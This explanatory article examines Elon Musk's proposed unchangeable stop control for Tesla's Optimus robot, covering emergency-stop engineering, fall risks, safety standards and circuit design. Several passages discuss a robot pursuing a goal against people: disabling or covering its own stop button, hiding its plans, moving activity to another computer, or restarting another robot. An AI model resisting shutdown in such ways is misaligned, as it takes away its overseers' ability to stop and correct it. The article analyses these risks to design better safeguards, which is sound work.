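# Elon Musk's tamper-proof stop button for robots, and whether an off switch can keep machines from turning against people

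## What Musk promised and what an off switch would have to do

Optimus is a humanoid robot that has to keep balancing to stay standing. The American carmaker Tesla is developing it for factory work and, later, for homes. In 2022 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, twice said publicly that the robot should have an onboard stop control that nobody could change over the internet. The second time, he explained why by referring to the *Terminator* films, in which machines turn on the people who built them.

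Most powerful machines have an off switch, and usually it only has to work and be within reach. Whether a switch can keep a robot that runs on artificial intelligence (AI) from harming people depends on more than that. The robot's maker can replace its software long after the sale. Thousands of robots of the same make, a fleet, may share that software and the maker's servers, so one mistake or break-in can reach them all. A capable enough system might also act to keep itself running, because it cannot finish a task once someone has switched it off. Musk has variously described the switch as a physical button, a remote control, a phone or a spoken command.

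### What Musk said, 2021 to 2023

Musk's first reassurance was mechanical. When he introduced the robot in August 2021, he said that a person could run away from it and most likely overpower it, according to a later Quartz article. If the motors impose those limits, they work without anyone having to notice a problem or press a button.

Musk discussed the stop control the following spring in an interview with Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conferences, filmed at Tesla's Texas factory on 6 April 2022 (EnergyNow, 2022). Anderson suggested that a walking robot was in one way an easier problem than a self-driving car, since a mistake at walking pace would cause embarrassment rather than deaths. Musk agreed, as long as the AI did not take over the robot and "murder us in our sleep or something", according to muskwords' transcript, *Elon Musk*. After they talked about robots that make dinner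 and look after grandmothers, Musk returned to the danger unprompted. He said one important safeguard would be a "localized ROM chip" inside the robot that Tesla could not update "over the air". ROM is read-only memory, which holds fixed instructions, and an over-the-air update is new software that a maker sends to a machine through a network.

As an example of what the chip would do, Musk said the robot would stop if anyone said "stop, stop". Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid robot production and price* gives the word three times. Musk did not reserve the command for the owner, so a guest, a child or a burglar could also stop the robot. Letting anyone stop the robot is the right choice if the robot is the danger, but it could be a problem if the robot is helping somebody down the stairs.

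Later in the same interview, Anderson asked Musk what worried him most. Musk said he worried about an artificial intelligence that "decouples from a collective human will" and goes in a direction people do not like. He suggested that Neuralink, his brain-implant company, might help, but conceded that he had no certain answer. He did not mention the ROM chip. He had described the chip as a safety feature for a household robot, and had called for an AI regulatory agency at almost the same point in the interview. He did not present the chip as a defence against superintelligent machines.

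Musk returned to the subject on 30 September 2022 at AI Day, where Tesla showed its first Optimus prototypes. Asked by an audience member about the end goal for the robot, Musk said he was not sure where it would end up. He said Tesla had to be careful not to go down "the terminator path" and was designing in safeguards so that people could stop the robot locally. He called it essential to have "basically a localized control ROM that you can't update over the internet". He also described this as "a localized stop button or remote control, something like that", and said it "cannot be changed".

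The Tesla team on stage was also asked that evening how people would correct the robot. They said they expected that they could operate it remotely and intervene when it did something bad, especially during training. They also hoped a person could stop a moving robot just by holding it. Because remote operation lets outside commands reach the robot, it matters what those commands cannot change.

Musk gave the other answer about 25 minutes after his remark on the stop button, when a questioner proposed opening the robot's design to outside developers. Musk worried about bad uses. He said owners would be able to give Optimus instructions, but these would be subject to "some laws of robotics that you cannot overcome", such as not harming others. The phrase recalls Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Unlike a stop button, which a person decides when to press, a law against harm relies on the robot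 to recognise when it is about to cause harm. Storing the law permanently on a memory chip would not help the robot do that.

In September 2023 Tesla released a video of Optimus sorting coloured blocks and stretching. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla shares Optimus robot's AI progress* pointed out a red button on the back of the robot's neck, which it took to be the power switch. The site also paraphrased a post by Musk on X saying that people would be able to pause Optimus or turn it off with a remote control or the owner's phone, that their decision would be final, and that Tesla would have no central override. This goes further than the 2022 statements. A company could leave the stop instructions on their chip unchanged and still send a command to resume work after someone had used them. The 2023 pledge rules that out. Using a phone is harder to reconcile with a "localized" control, because a phone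 can reach a robot either directly by short-range radio or through the maker's servers, and only the direct link would still work if the internet were down or the wrong people controlled the servers.

### How the promise became a tamper-proof button

The news agency AFP covered AI Day, and newspapers in several countries ran its story, including Dawn in Pakistan (*No Terminator*, 2022) and The Vibes in Malaysia (*No Terminator*, 2022). AFP wrote that Tesla was building in safeguards including "a stop button that can't be tampered with". This is a paraphrase, and it is firmer than what Musk said. AFP dropped his "basically" and "something like that", along with the remote control he mentioned as an alternative to the button. The largest change is that "tampered with" also covers physical interference, whereas Musk said "cannot be changed" and named only the internet as a route of change.

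Quartz had similarly changed Musk's claims in April. Musk had said that a local chip was "gonna be important", but Quartz reported that he was already implementing it, along with quick commands that would "instantly deactivate" the robot. Musk had said only that the robot would stop. Deactivating can be very different from stopping for a robot that falls over when its motors go slack.

The robot's maker could tamper with the stop through a software update, and an intruder could do so by breaking into the maker's servers or the robot's own connection. Musk's chip addresses both threats if they come through the network. An owner could open the casing and cut a wire because the stop kept interrupting the robot's work. The robot could also tamper with the stop, either with its hands or through its own software if its main computer can write to the chip. Musk has not publicly addressed tampering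 by the owner or the robot.

Tesla does not appear to have published a specification or test results for the stop control since then. This judgement is based on a lack of news coverage, so a technical document that no journalist reported may well exist. A useful specification would state which circuit the stop acts on, how quickly the robot stops, what happens to anything it is carrying, and who can restart it. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell whether the present robot contains the control ROM of 2022 or the engineers later dropped the plan.

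### Where Optimus stands in December 2026

At AI Day in 2022, Musk thought people could receive an Optimus within three to five years, which meant by September 2027 at the latest. The present schedule just misses that date. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, he said he expected "a very useful robot", made at scale, in roughly the fourth quarter of 2027, according to a CNN report in KSL's *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*. 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*, reported from the same meeting that deliveries to customers outside Tesla should begin around the end of 2027 and that Tesla has started building a second robot factory in Austin.

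Tesla has begun producing Optimus on a line in Fremont, California, with a planned capacity of a million robots a year. Actual output is less clear. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, put it at several hundred a week in September. Tesla's third-quarter report lists the robot as in "Early Ramp", leaves the capacity column blank and gives no figure for output or orders, as 易 (2026) pointed out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. The company has not opened orders, announced a price or booked any revenue from Optimus, and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) adds that Musk did not promise a million robots for 2027.

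On the October earnings call, Musk said Optimus still needs work on its AI, its electromechanical design (especially the hands) and its durability, so that a robot does not wear out after a month. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in-house, in what it calls an Optimus Academy, and that the first outside customers will be companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock jobs. Until those deliveries start, mostly Tesla's own staff and guests will be within reach of an Optimus stop button, and customers will have no robot of their own to try it on.

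The *Terminator* comparison has outlasted the talk of a ROM chip. At the December meeting, Musk said he hoped people would look forward to a future more like *Star Trek* than *Terminator* (史, 2026, *特斯拉股东会实录*).

### Four ways a robot can become dangerous

A humanoid of this type has several layers of control. At the top, a planner turns a request such as "clear the table" into a list of steps. The planner may be a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a text, and can therefore answer questions, follow instructions and write plans. At AI Day, Musk described a robot that would break a high-level instruction down into actions, but he didn't specify the software. Below the planner, another learned program turns camera images into movements. Tesla summed up its 2023 version as "video in, controls out". At the bottom, electronics feed power to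 the motors. A stop command can act at any of these levels, and the lower it acts, the fewer other parts of the robot have to be working for it to take effect.

People often confuse four ways things can go wrong. Recent incidents with other companies' robots, not Tesla's Optimus, illustrate three of them. The cases below come from Baller Alert's *Tesla Optimus Robots Enter Production as Safety Fears Grow*, an entertainment site's digest of other outlets' reporting, so some details may be inaccurate.

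- **A fault.** The robot does something that nobody intended, because a part breaks, the software contains an error or the machine misjudges where people are. In March 2026 a humanoid swung its arm towards the spectators during a dance demonstration in China's Shaanxi province and hit a child in the face.
- **A hijacking.** An outsider takes control. Researchers found a weakness in several robots by the Chinese maker Unitree in 2025 that could have let attackers take them over by wireless, and further weaknesses in one of its humanoids came to light in August 2026.
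- **A harmful order.** The robot works as designed, and the person in charge of it uses it to do harm. Police in Cologne seized a humanoid in October 2026 after it allegedly harassed a 16-year-old girl. Investigators were looking into whether two young men had steered it live or programmed it beforehand.
- **A goal pursued against people.** Nothing has broken, no outsider has got in and nobody has asked for harm, but the system is working towards some result and people are in the way. This is the *Terminator* case, though it requires no hatred and no consciousness, only a machine that is good at reaching a result its makers did not want or did not think through. None of the incidents above is an example.

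These four causes can overlap. A language model takes orders in ordinary words, so an outsider who can talk to the robot, or hold up a sign in front of its camera, may not need to break into anything. To somebody standing in front of a swinging arm, all four may look the same. A stop button is useful here because the person pressing it does not need to know the cause. But the cause matters a great deal for whether the button is still connected, whether the person knows to press it, and whether pressing it is enough.

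### Six conditions

For an off switch to prevent a harm, all six of the following have to hold.

1. The stop halts the robot's body safely.
2. Nobody, whether maker, owner, intruder or the robot itself, can alter or disable the stop.
3. The machine does not act to keep people from pressing it.
4. Someone knows in time that it needs pressing.
5. Halting the body ends the danger.
6. Whoever holds the switch is not the threat.

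The stop button fails if any one of the six conditions fails. If each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would hold together only about 53 times in a hundred. The nine in ten is a made-up figure, and real odds would vary with the danger. A robot with a broken sensor does not guard its own button, so the third condition holds in an ordinary fault. A machine with a goal that shutdown would frustrate has a reason to undermine several conditions at once. It could disable the button, hide its plans until it is too late, or move the harmful part of its activity to another computer, where it would continue after the robot's body was halted.

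Musk's chip covers the part of the second condition that concerns changes made over the internet. The spoken command would let people stop a robot quickly once they saw the need, but it would not help them see it. In these statements, Musk has not explained how a balancing robot would stop without falling on the person who gave the command. The 2023 pledge that Tesla would have no override is relevant to the sixth condition because it would keep the company from cancelling an owner's stop, but it does not address an owner who means harm. Musk told the AI Day audience that Tesla's shareholders could hold the company to account, and that "it's very important that I can't just do what I want". He has since said that he wants a strong influence over what he calls Tesla's "robot army".

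## Emergency stops on factory machines and why a walking robot is harder to stop

Factory machines have had red stop buttons for decades, and these already provide much of what Musk described. The button works locally, even if the machine's main computer has crashed. But the design relies on the machine being safe without power, and a robot that has to balance is not.

### From the button to the motor

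An emergency stop is a safety function that lets a person halt a machine with a single action, overriding its other commands. On a typical factory machine, it works in five steps.

1. Someone hits the button. The push forces electrical contacts apart, and a latch keeps the button down until somebody twists or pulls it out again.
2. The open contacts interrupt a current that flows for as long as the machine may run. A cut cable or a loose plug interrupts the same current, so most wiring faults stop the machine instead of silently disabling the button.
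3. The current runs through two separate circuits, or channels, to a safety relay or a small safety controller, which is a computer reserved for this job. If only one channel opens, perhaps because a contact has welded shut in the other, the relay still stops the machine. It then blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault.
4. The relay withdraws an enabling signal from the motor drive, the electronics that feed current to the motor.
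5. Brakes hold the moving parts. In a common design an electromagnet keeps each brake open against a spring, so the brake clamps when the power goes.

Safe torque off acts in the fourth step. This kind of electric motor turns because power semiconductors in the drive switch the current on and off in a pattern that makes a magnetic field rotate. According to *Safe torque off function*, a chapter in a drive manual, the function disables the control voltage of those semiconductors, so the drive cannot produce the torque that turns the motor. The drive can stay connected to its power supply. *Safety concept*, by the German drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, states that the function is available in any operating mode and with any settings, and that the motor coasts to a halt when it is activated.

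This sequence works even if the machine's main computer has failed or doesn't detect that someone has pressed the button. Protecting the circuit from tampering is a separate problem.

The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function — Principles for design* (2015), requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override everything else in every operating mode, without impairing other protective functions such as the release of trapped people. The machine must stay stopped until a person deliberately resets the button, and the reset must not restart it. Stopping must not create additional hazards. The design must also let people press the button without first weighing the consequences, for example when they see a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller.

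The standard treats the emergency stop as a backup that cannot replace guards and other safety measures. It also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A humanoid might qualify for that exemption, depending on how it stops.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the motors at once. On a robot arm, Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes this as an uncontrolled stop, in which each joint brakes as fast as possible and the arm may leave its programmed path.
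- **Category 1** uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

Safe torque off by itself gives a category 0 stop, the simplest kind. It is not always the quickest, because a heavy spinning wheel may coast for a long time, whereas a powered motor could brake it in seconds. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, engineers may use categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, but not category 2. Category 2 leaves the power on, so a software fault or a stray command could set the machine moving again.

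This rule is a problem for the spoken command that Musk described in 2022. A humanoid that stands still when it hears "stop" keeps using its motors to stay upright, so this is a category 2 stop. That may be sensible when the robot is about to put a plate in the wrong cupboard, but it does not meet the usual requirement for an emergency.

### How often a stop may fail

No circuit is perfectly reliable, so engineers limit how often a safety function may fail. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, has five performance levels, from a (the least reliable) to e (the most). IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains in its guide that designers determine the required level by asking whether the injury could be permanent or fatal, whether people are often near the hazard, and whether they could still get out of the way.

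When an injury could be permanent and people are often nearby, the required level is e if they can hardly avoid the injury and d if they can usually step aside. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group at the engineering association IEEE, says that industrial robots generally need level d for their most important safety functions. A humanoid working around a toddler could well need level e, because a toddler can't be relied on to step aside.

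To reach a level, designers choose durable components, build in self-tests and add a second channel so that the stop still works after a single fault. They must also guard against anything that could disable both channels at once, such as dirt, overheating or a short circuit. IFA describes a points system for these precautions, in which a two-channel design must score at least 65 out of 100.

Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that keep the stop from working. The table applies the ranges given by Certifico, a compliance website, to a million robots, the planned yearly capacity of Tesla's Fremont line. If each robot ran 16 hours a day, the fleet would run for a total of 16 million hours a day.

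| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, per robot | Failures per day in a million robots |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 160 to 1,600 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 48 to 160 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 16 to 48 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1.6 to 16 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.16 to 1.6 |

At level d, up to 16 robots a day could lose their emergency stop. At level e, that would fall to between one every six days and about three every two days.

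A failure of this kind matters only if someone needs the stop before anyone finds the fault. Suppose, using invented figures, that each robot tests its stop circuit every morning and that someone needs its emergency stop once a year. A fault then stays hidden for 8 hours on average, out of the 5,840 hours that a robot runs in a year, so the chance that the year's one emergency falls in that gap is about 1 in 730. With up to 5,840 failures a year across the fleet, people would press a stop button that doesn't work up to 8 times a year.

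If the robots tested the circuit only every 60 days, a fault would stay hidden for an average of 480 running hours, and the number would rise to about 480 times a year. Testing every day instead reduces that number sixtyfold in this example, while moving from level d to level e reduces the maximum allowed rate of dangerous failures tenfold.

These figures cover only random hardware failures. IFA distinguishes these from systematic faults, which are present from the design stage, and notes that software accounts for a large share of systematic faults. Designers have to address them through careful development and testing. An average hourly failure rate doesn't predict how many robots will fail on the day something triggers a fault in their shared stop software.

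### What happens when a humanoid loses power

When a robot arm bolted to the floor loses power, its brakes clamp and hold it in place. A humanoid may fall over even if every joint locks. Prather and Keller say that designers must assume a locked pose is unstable, because a walking robot is often partway through a step or leaning to offset a load.

The same report gives the average humanoid now on the market a height of 163 cm and a mass of 66 kg. The simplest model of its fall is a stiff, uniform rod of that height and mass, tipping over around its feet. The rod's centre of mass starts at half its length *L* and ends at the floor, so the energy released is

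*E* = *mgL*/2 = 66 × 9.81 × 1.63 / 2 ≈ 530 joules.

A 25 kg sack of cement dropped from a little over two metres has about the same energy. The top of the rod hits the floor at √(3*gL*), or about 6.9 metres per second (25 km/h). A rod that starts from rest at a five-degree lean takes about 1.2 seconds to fall. An alert adult might step aside in that time, but a small child or someone using a walking frame probably would not.

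A real robot would usually do less damage than this, because its knees and hips tend to fold when the motors go slack and only part of its energy would go into a person it hit. But a robot that was already walking or carrying something would have more energy. Prather and Keller also warn that a humanoid could trap anyone or anything underneath it, including pets, toddlers and elderly people. Almost all current models have a hard shell of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

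Simply cutting the power therefore conflicts with two of the demands in ISO 13850, because it creates an additional hazard and makes the person at the button think about consequences, such as who is standing in front of the robot. An ordinary factory circuit does not bring a humanoid's body to a safe halt, which is the first of the six conditions.

In December 2025, an Optimus robot fell over at a Tesla event in Miami. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the robot was handing out water bottles when it knocked some off a desk, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Some people who saw the video guessed that a remote operator had taken off a virtual-reality headset and that the robot had copied the movement. Tesla did not immediately respond to questions, and the cause remains unconfirmed. There is no report that anyone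 had pressed a stop button. If that guess is right, the robot fell with its motors still powered, so keeping the power on would not be enough to keep a humanoid upright.

### Crouching, sitting down and locking the joints

The obvious alternative is to let the robot lower itself before the power goes off. This is a category 1 stop, and it can end in a crouch, a kneel or a sitting position. The lower the robot gets, the less energy a fall can release. If the average humanoid folds up until its centre of mass is 40 cm above the floor, a fall releases about half as much energy as it would from standing. If the robot ends in a pose it can hold without power, it won't fall when the power is cut.

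According to *Built for the Real World*, by the American company Agility Robotics, its humanoid robot Digit once used an external safety controller, and communication problems between the two could make Digit fall. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which also takes effect if the robot loses communication. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* adds that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently and safely.

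Agility's experience is relevant to Musk's idea of stopping Optimus by remote control or phone. If a wireless link is the only way to stop the robot, a cautious designer would make the robot stop whenever the link drops. The robot would then need to be able to stop safely at any moment, including many when nobody had asked it to stop.

A controlled stop depends on the software still working, which a category 0 stop does not. To crouch, the robot needs its battery, motor drives, joint sensors, tilt sensors and balance program to keep working for another second or more, and someone may be pressing the button because one of those has gone wrong. A timer can limit the damage by cutting the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the robot has got down, but if the crouch has failed by then, the robot still falls.

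Locking the joints is fast, needs no balance software, and stops an arm that is swinging at somebody. But a robot with locked joints topples like the stiff rod in the calculation above, and its knees can't fold to soften the fall. Locking is probably the best choice when the robot is already low or has its weight squarely over both feet, and a poor one mid-step.

How a robot can safely stop also depends on what it is holding. ISO notes that some equipment may have to keep operating during an emergency stop, such as a magnetic clamp that would otherwise release a piece of metal. A humanoid holding a pan of boiling water may likewise need to keep its grip. Prather and Keller expect future models to help elderly people out of bed, where letting go, crouching or freezing could each hurt the person being helped.

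In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how often a controlled stop would work during one task. A Unitree G1 humanoid took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another spot and released it. The emergency stop was a program that brought the robot to a standing position with both feet on the ground and its arms in a default posture. The researchers took snapshots throughout the task and simulated the stop from each one, counting any fall or collision as a failure.

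The stop failed from almost 3 in 10 of the moments sampled at regular intervals, and from about 35 percent of the snapshots recorded on the real robot. Typically, the legs stayed still while the upper body hit something as it moved to its default posture, because the stop program did not account for the surroundings; most failures did not involve a fall. The failures clustered around picking the object up and putting it down. A stop program that held the arms still might have avoided many of them, so the result is stronger evidence about this particular stop than about humanoids in general. But it shows that a stop can be dangerous even when it keeps the robot on its feet.

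Sun and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict continuously whether a stop would succeed. A robot with such a monitor could stop before it reached a position from which it could not stop safely. At a strict setting, the network detected 99.4 percent of the unsafe moments in simulation, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the safe ones. A more balanced setting classified about 94 percent of both correctly. In five new runs by the physical robot, the network correctly identified 94 percent of the unsafe moments and 70 percent of the safe ones. When the simulated floor had more grip than usual, the robot's feet caught as it braked, and the network missed a quarter of the unsafe moments.

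The researchers argue that a detection rate above 99 percent satisfies SIL 2, a reliability grade from a related standard that roughly matches performance level d. This comparison is weak because, for a function in constant use, SIL 2 limits dangerous failures per hour of operation, whereas the 99 percent is a share of test moments. The robot goes through unsafe moments every time it picks something up, so a monitor that misses 6 in every 1,000 of them could easily miss one in a day's work, while level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours.

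Another approach is to accept that some falls are unavoidable. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) combines two learned estimates of whether the robot can still stop safely. The robot attempts the stop only if both indicate that it can. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, which resists movement, so it falls more softly than it would with slack motors. This is better than attempting a stop that is bound to fail, but it means the robot's software determines whether pressing the button leads to a stop or a fall, and the person pressing it may not know which to expect.

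### Standards for robots that balance

The IEEE study group concluded that a robot that balances actively will always have some risk of falling. Prather and Keller recommend agreed ways to measure stability and standard tests, with minimum scores that depend on where the robot will work. In their sample tests, examiners would push a standing robot, send it over uneven ground with a load, and make it fall to measure the force of the impact. They also call for standards on how a robot should respond when it falls.

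They suggest physical features such as soft contact points, airbags and a low centre of gravity. They also suggest making the robot fall away from people nearby, although it would need to detect where those people are. As an example of a possible rule, they describe a robot that stands almost still whenever someone is closer to it than its own height.

The report also explains why performance levels do not fit balance very well. Engineers can estimate how often a relay will fail because a part breaks, but a robot can fail to regain its balance with every part working, because the floor is slippery or the shove too hard. The group therefore thinks success rates in realistic conditions are a better measure, as with self-driving cars, but it found no standard tests for measuring them. A manufacturer can show that the circuit behind a humanoid's stop button reaches level d, but has no comparable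 way to show how reliably the robot will then crouch.

ISO is writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. By June 2026 it was a committee draft under consultation, and there is no sign that it has advanced since. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, published by Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting. That points to publication in mid-2028 at the earliest, several months after Tesla hopes to start delivering Optimus to outside customers. The work has also revealed serious disagreement among roboticists over how strict the rules should be, The Information reported.

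Even the finished standard would not cover every Optimus. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out robots whose travel a person controls entirely by remote. For robots in the home, ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482 on personal care robots. ISO 13482 calls for manufacturers to minimise the risk of overturning and falling, but Prather and Keller found that it refers them to wheelchair stability tests for the details.

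## Building a stop circuit that software cannot change

Musk's control ROM would hold stop instructions that Tesla could not rewrite over the internet. Such memory is easy to make, but whether it protects anyone depends on what lies between the stop signal and the motors.

### Where the main computer can get in the way

Suppose someone says "stop" to a humanoid robot. A microphone turns the sound into an electrical signal, and a speech program recognises the word and sends a command to the software that controls movement. That software sends new instructions to the motor drives, which change the current in the motors. One main computer could run both programs, and this is the cheapest design because the robot needs that computer for talking and walking anyway.

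Now add Musk's chip to this robot. It holds a short routine that sets the speed of every motor to zero, and nobody can alter it. But the main computer still has to fetch the routine and run it, and ordinary software determines when that happens. A software update could break the stop in several places without touching the chip:

- The speech program might no longer pass on the word "stop", or might pass it on only in the owner's voice.
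- The main computer might run a different stop routine from its ordinary memory and never read the chip.
- The routine might set the speed to zero, only for the walking program to set it back a hundredth of a second later.
- The motor drives run small programs of their own. If the main computer can update those, a new version could ignore the stop.

A programmer who rewrites the speech software and accidentally leaves out one connection would have the same effect on every robot that installs the update.

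"Read-only" is also a loose term. In the strictest kind of ROM, the factory builds the contents into the chip's wiring. Another kind lets the maker write once, by burning tiny fuses. Many devices instead use ordinary rewritable memory with a write lock. If the lock is a soldered wire, someone has to open the robot to remove it, but if it is a software setting, software may be able to clear it. A fixed program may also use numbers stored in rewritable memory. If one of those numbers is how long the robot has to crouch before the power goes off, an update could change it from one second to a year.

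### A separate path to the motors

A stronger design keeps the main computer out of the stop circuit, as a factory emergency stop does. For a humanoid robot, it would have four main parts.

1. **A separate processor with fixed code.** A small safety processor runs a program from true read-only memory, which also holds all its time limits. The main computer can receive status reports from this processor but has no connection through which to rewrite its program or settings.
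2. **Its own power and sensors.** A small battery keeps the safety processor running if the main supply fails. Its own sensors on the joints show whether the robot has really stopped. Without them it would depend on the main computer for that information, and the main computer may be the part that has gone wrong.
3. **Direct authority over the motor drives.** A wire runs from the safety processor to the safe torque off input of every drive. The main computer controls how the robot moves, but the drives produce no torque unless the safety processor also permits it.
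4. **A regular "all is well" signal.** The main computer has to send the safety processor a pulse at short intervals, and a missing pulse halts the robot. If the pulses come every 10 milliseconds and the limit is three missed pulses, the stop begins within about 30 milliseconds. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 6 cm in that time.

The drives can require pulses from the safety processor in the same way, so the robot stops if the processor dies or a wire breaks. A steady "on" voltage would be easier to arrange, but a short circuit could produce one by accident.

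The "all is well" signal is a good way to detect crashes but a poor way to detect hijackings, because an intruder who controls the main computer can keep the pulses going while the robot attacks someone. Engineers can make the test harder by having the safety processor send a changing calculation and wait for the right answer. This would expose a program stuck in a loop, but an intruder with full control could do the calculation too. The design still needs a person to notice the danger and use the stop if the robot is hijacked or pursues a harmful goal.

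A legged robot needs power to balance, so a timer could give the main computer a moment to lower the robot before the safety processor cuts the power. But a hijacker could use that moment to attack. In 1.5 seconds, a hand moving at 2 metres per second can travel 3 metres, enough for several blows. The designers could cut power to the arms immediately and keep the legs powered until the timer ends, although slack arms would drop whatever they were carrying and might upset the robot's balance. Or they could put a program that makes the robot crouch in the safety processor, but it would be far longer than the rest of the fixed code, and nobody could correct it after the sale.

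Restarting needs the same protection as stopping. A restart control on the robot's body, connected only to the safety processor, would keep software updates and intruders from clearing a stop. It would also help Tesla keep Musk's 2023 promise that the person's decision would be final.

This design prevents the maker or an intruder from changing the stop circuit over the network, and the robot from changing it through its own software. An owner could still open the robot and bridge a wire, though a sealed housing and automatic tests of the circuit would make that harder. A robot could try the same on itself or on another robot. The maker could also fit a different chip in the next production batch without saying so. Because the code is fixed, an inspector can easily check for this by reading the program from a few robots and comparing it with a published copy, and doesn't have to repeat the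 check after every software update.

### Button, remote control, phone or voice

At various times, Musk has mentioned four ways to trigger the stop. They differ in who can use them and how they can fail.

| Trigger | Reach | Likely failures | False alarms | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the body | Arm's length | Person can't get to it; robot falls on it | Knocks and leaning | Anyone nearby can press it; a robot can cover it |
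| Radio remote | Across a room or building | Flat battery, lost remote, interference | Lost signal, if that also stops the robot | Theft, jamming |
| Phone | Nearby by direct radio; anywhere through servers | Locked screen, flat battery, app or server fault | Accidental taps | Stolen account, possibly for many robots |
| Spoken word | Earshot | Noise, misheard speech, a person who can't speak | Conversation, television | Anyone who can shout or play a recording |

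A button needs the fewest working parts, and its wire can run straight to the safety processor, but it can be hard to reach. Tesla's 2023 video showed a red button on the back of Optimus's neck, so a person would have to come within range of the arms to press it. The neck of a humanoid of average height is roughly 1.4 metres up, above the 1.22-metre limit that American accessibility rules generally set for controls so that people in wheelchairs can reach them. If the robot falls on its back, as an Optimus did in Miami in 2025, the button ends up underneath it.

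The robot's own hands can also reach its neck. A robot with some reason to keep running could cover the button, and shaping the button for human fingers won't stop a robot hand modelled on human ones from operating it. Once someone has pressed the button, the halted robot can't twist it back out because its motors have no power, but another robot could. Requiring a key to restart the robot would help, provided nobody leaves the key in the lock.

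A radio remote lets people stay at a distance, but unless it sends a regular signal, the robot can't distinguish a remote that nobody is pressing from one with a flat battery. If the robot stops whenever it loses that signal, every long interruption causes a false alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that this happens once in 100 hours of operation. A robot running 16 hours a day would stop needlessly about every six days, and a fleet of a million robots would have 160,000 such stops a day. If one stop in a thousand ended in a fall, the remotes would cause 160 falls a day. Ignoring lost signals would avoid those falls, but then a person might not discover that the remote was out of range until they needed to stop the robot.

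A phone has the same radio problems, and its user has to find it, unlock it and open an app while the robot is moving. The app is also ordinary software that the maker can change over the internet, so a phone could be a convenient extra trigger but a poor choice as the only one. If the command travels through the maker's servers, someone who takes over the account could also stop the robot, and perhaps restart it if the design allows that.

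Voice is the easiest trigger to use when a person's hands are full or the robot is holding them. It is also the hardest to build into fixed code, because recognising "stop" from a frightened child in a noisy kitchen takes much more software than reading a switch. Anyone nearby who shouts "stop", or even a television programme, could halt every robot in a care-home lounge, including one lifting a resident out of a chair. Restricting the command to registered voices would prevent some of these false stops, but it would also keep a guest from using the command in an emergency.

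A sensible compromise is to give the triggers different effects. The spoken word could make the robot hold still and keep its balance, while the button could start the timed shutdown that ends with the power off. A prank would then usually interrupt the robot's work for a few seconds. Holding still isn't always harmless, though, because someone halfway out of a chair might still need the robot to finish lowering them.

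Several triggers are better than one only if they don't share a weak point. Suppose that in an emergency a person can reach the button half the time, and the robot picks up a spoken stop command nine times in ten. If these chances are independent, both triggers fail only 5 percent of the time. But if the spoken command passes through the main computer and an intruder controls that computer, the person can rely only on the button, and the failure rate rises to 50 percent.

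### Code that nobody can repair

The drawback of unchangeable code is that nobody can patch its flaws. Suppose a safety processor counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number, a common format. The count reaches its limit after 2³² milliseconds, or about 49.7 days, and restarts from zero. If the programmer overlooked this, the timer that should cut the power might never run out on a robot that had been on for seven weeks. Tests lasting a few days would not reveal the problem.

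With an over-the-air update, the maker could fix most of the fleet within days. With true read-only memory, a technician would have to open every robot and replace the chip. At half an hour each, a million robots would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 technicians working for a year. Until the repair, owners would have to either use a robot with a known fault in its stop circuit or do without it. Publishing the fault would warn them, but it would also show attackers what to exploit.

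The best way to limit this risk is to keep the fixed part very small. If the circuit checks only whether the button is out, whether the pulses are arriving and whether the supply voltage is right, there are eight possible combinations, and a tester can try all of them at different timings. Engineers can even build it from relays or simple logic chips, with no program. Speech recognition and crouching are much too complicated for that, but they can stay in software that the maker updates, as long as that software can request a stop but can't cancel one that came from the button. A bad update might then keep the robot from recognizing a spoken "stop", but the button would still work.

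Musk's two descriptions from 2022 differ on whether the stop could be repaired. A ROM that nobody can update "over the internet" could still accept a repair through a cable, with a technician moving a switch inside the robot, but a stop that "cannot be changed" would allow no repairs. Allowing repairs by cable seems better for any code too complex to test completely. An attacker would have to visit the robots one at a time, whereas a network attack could reach a whole fleet, though a dishonest technician or owner could still misuse the access.

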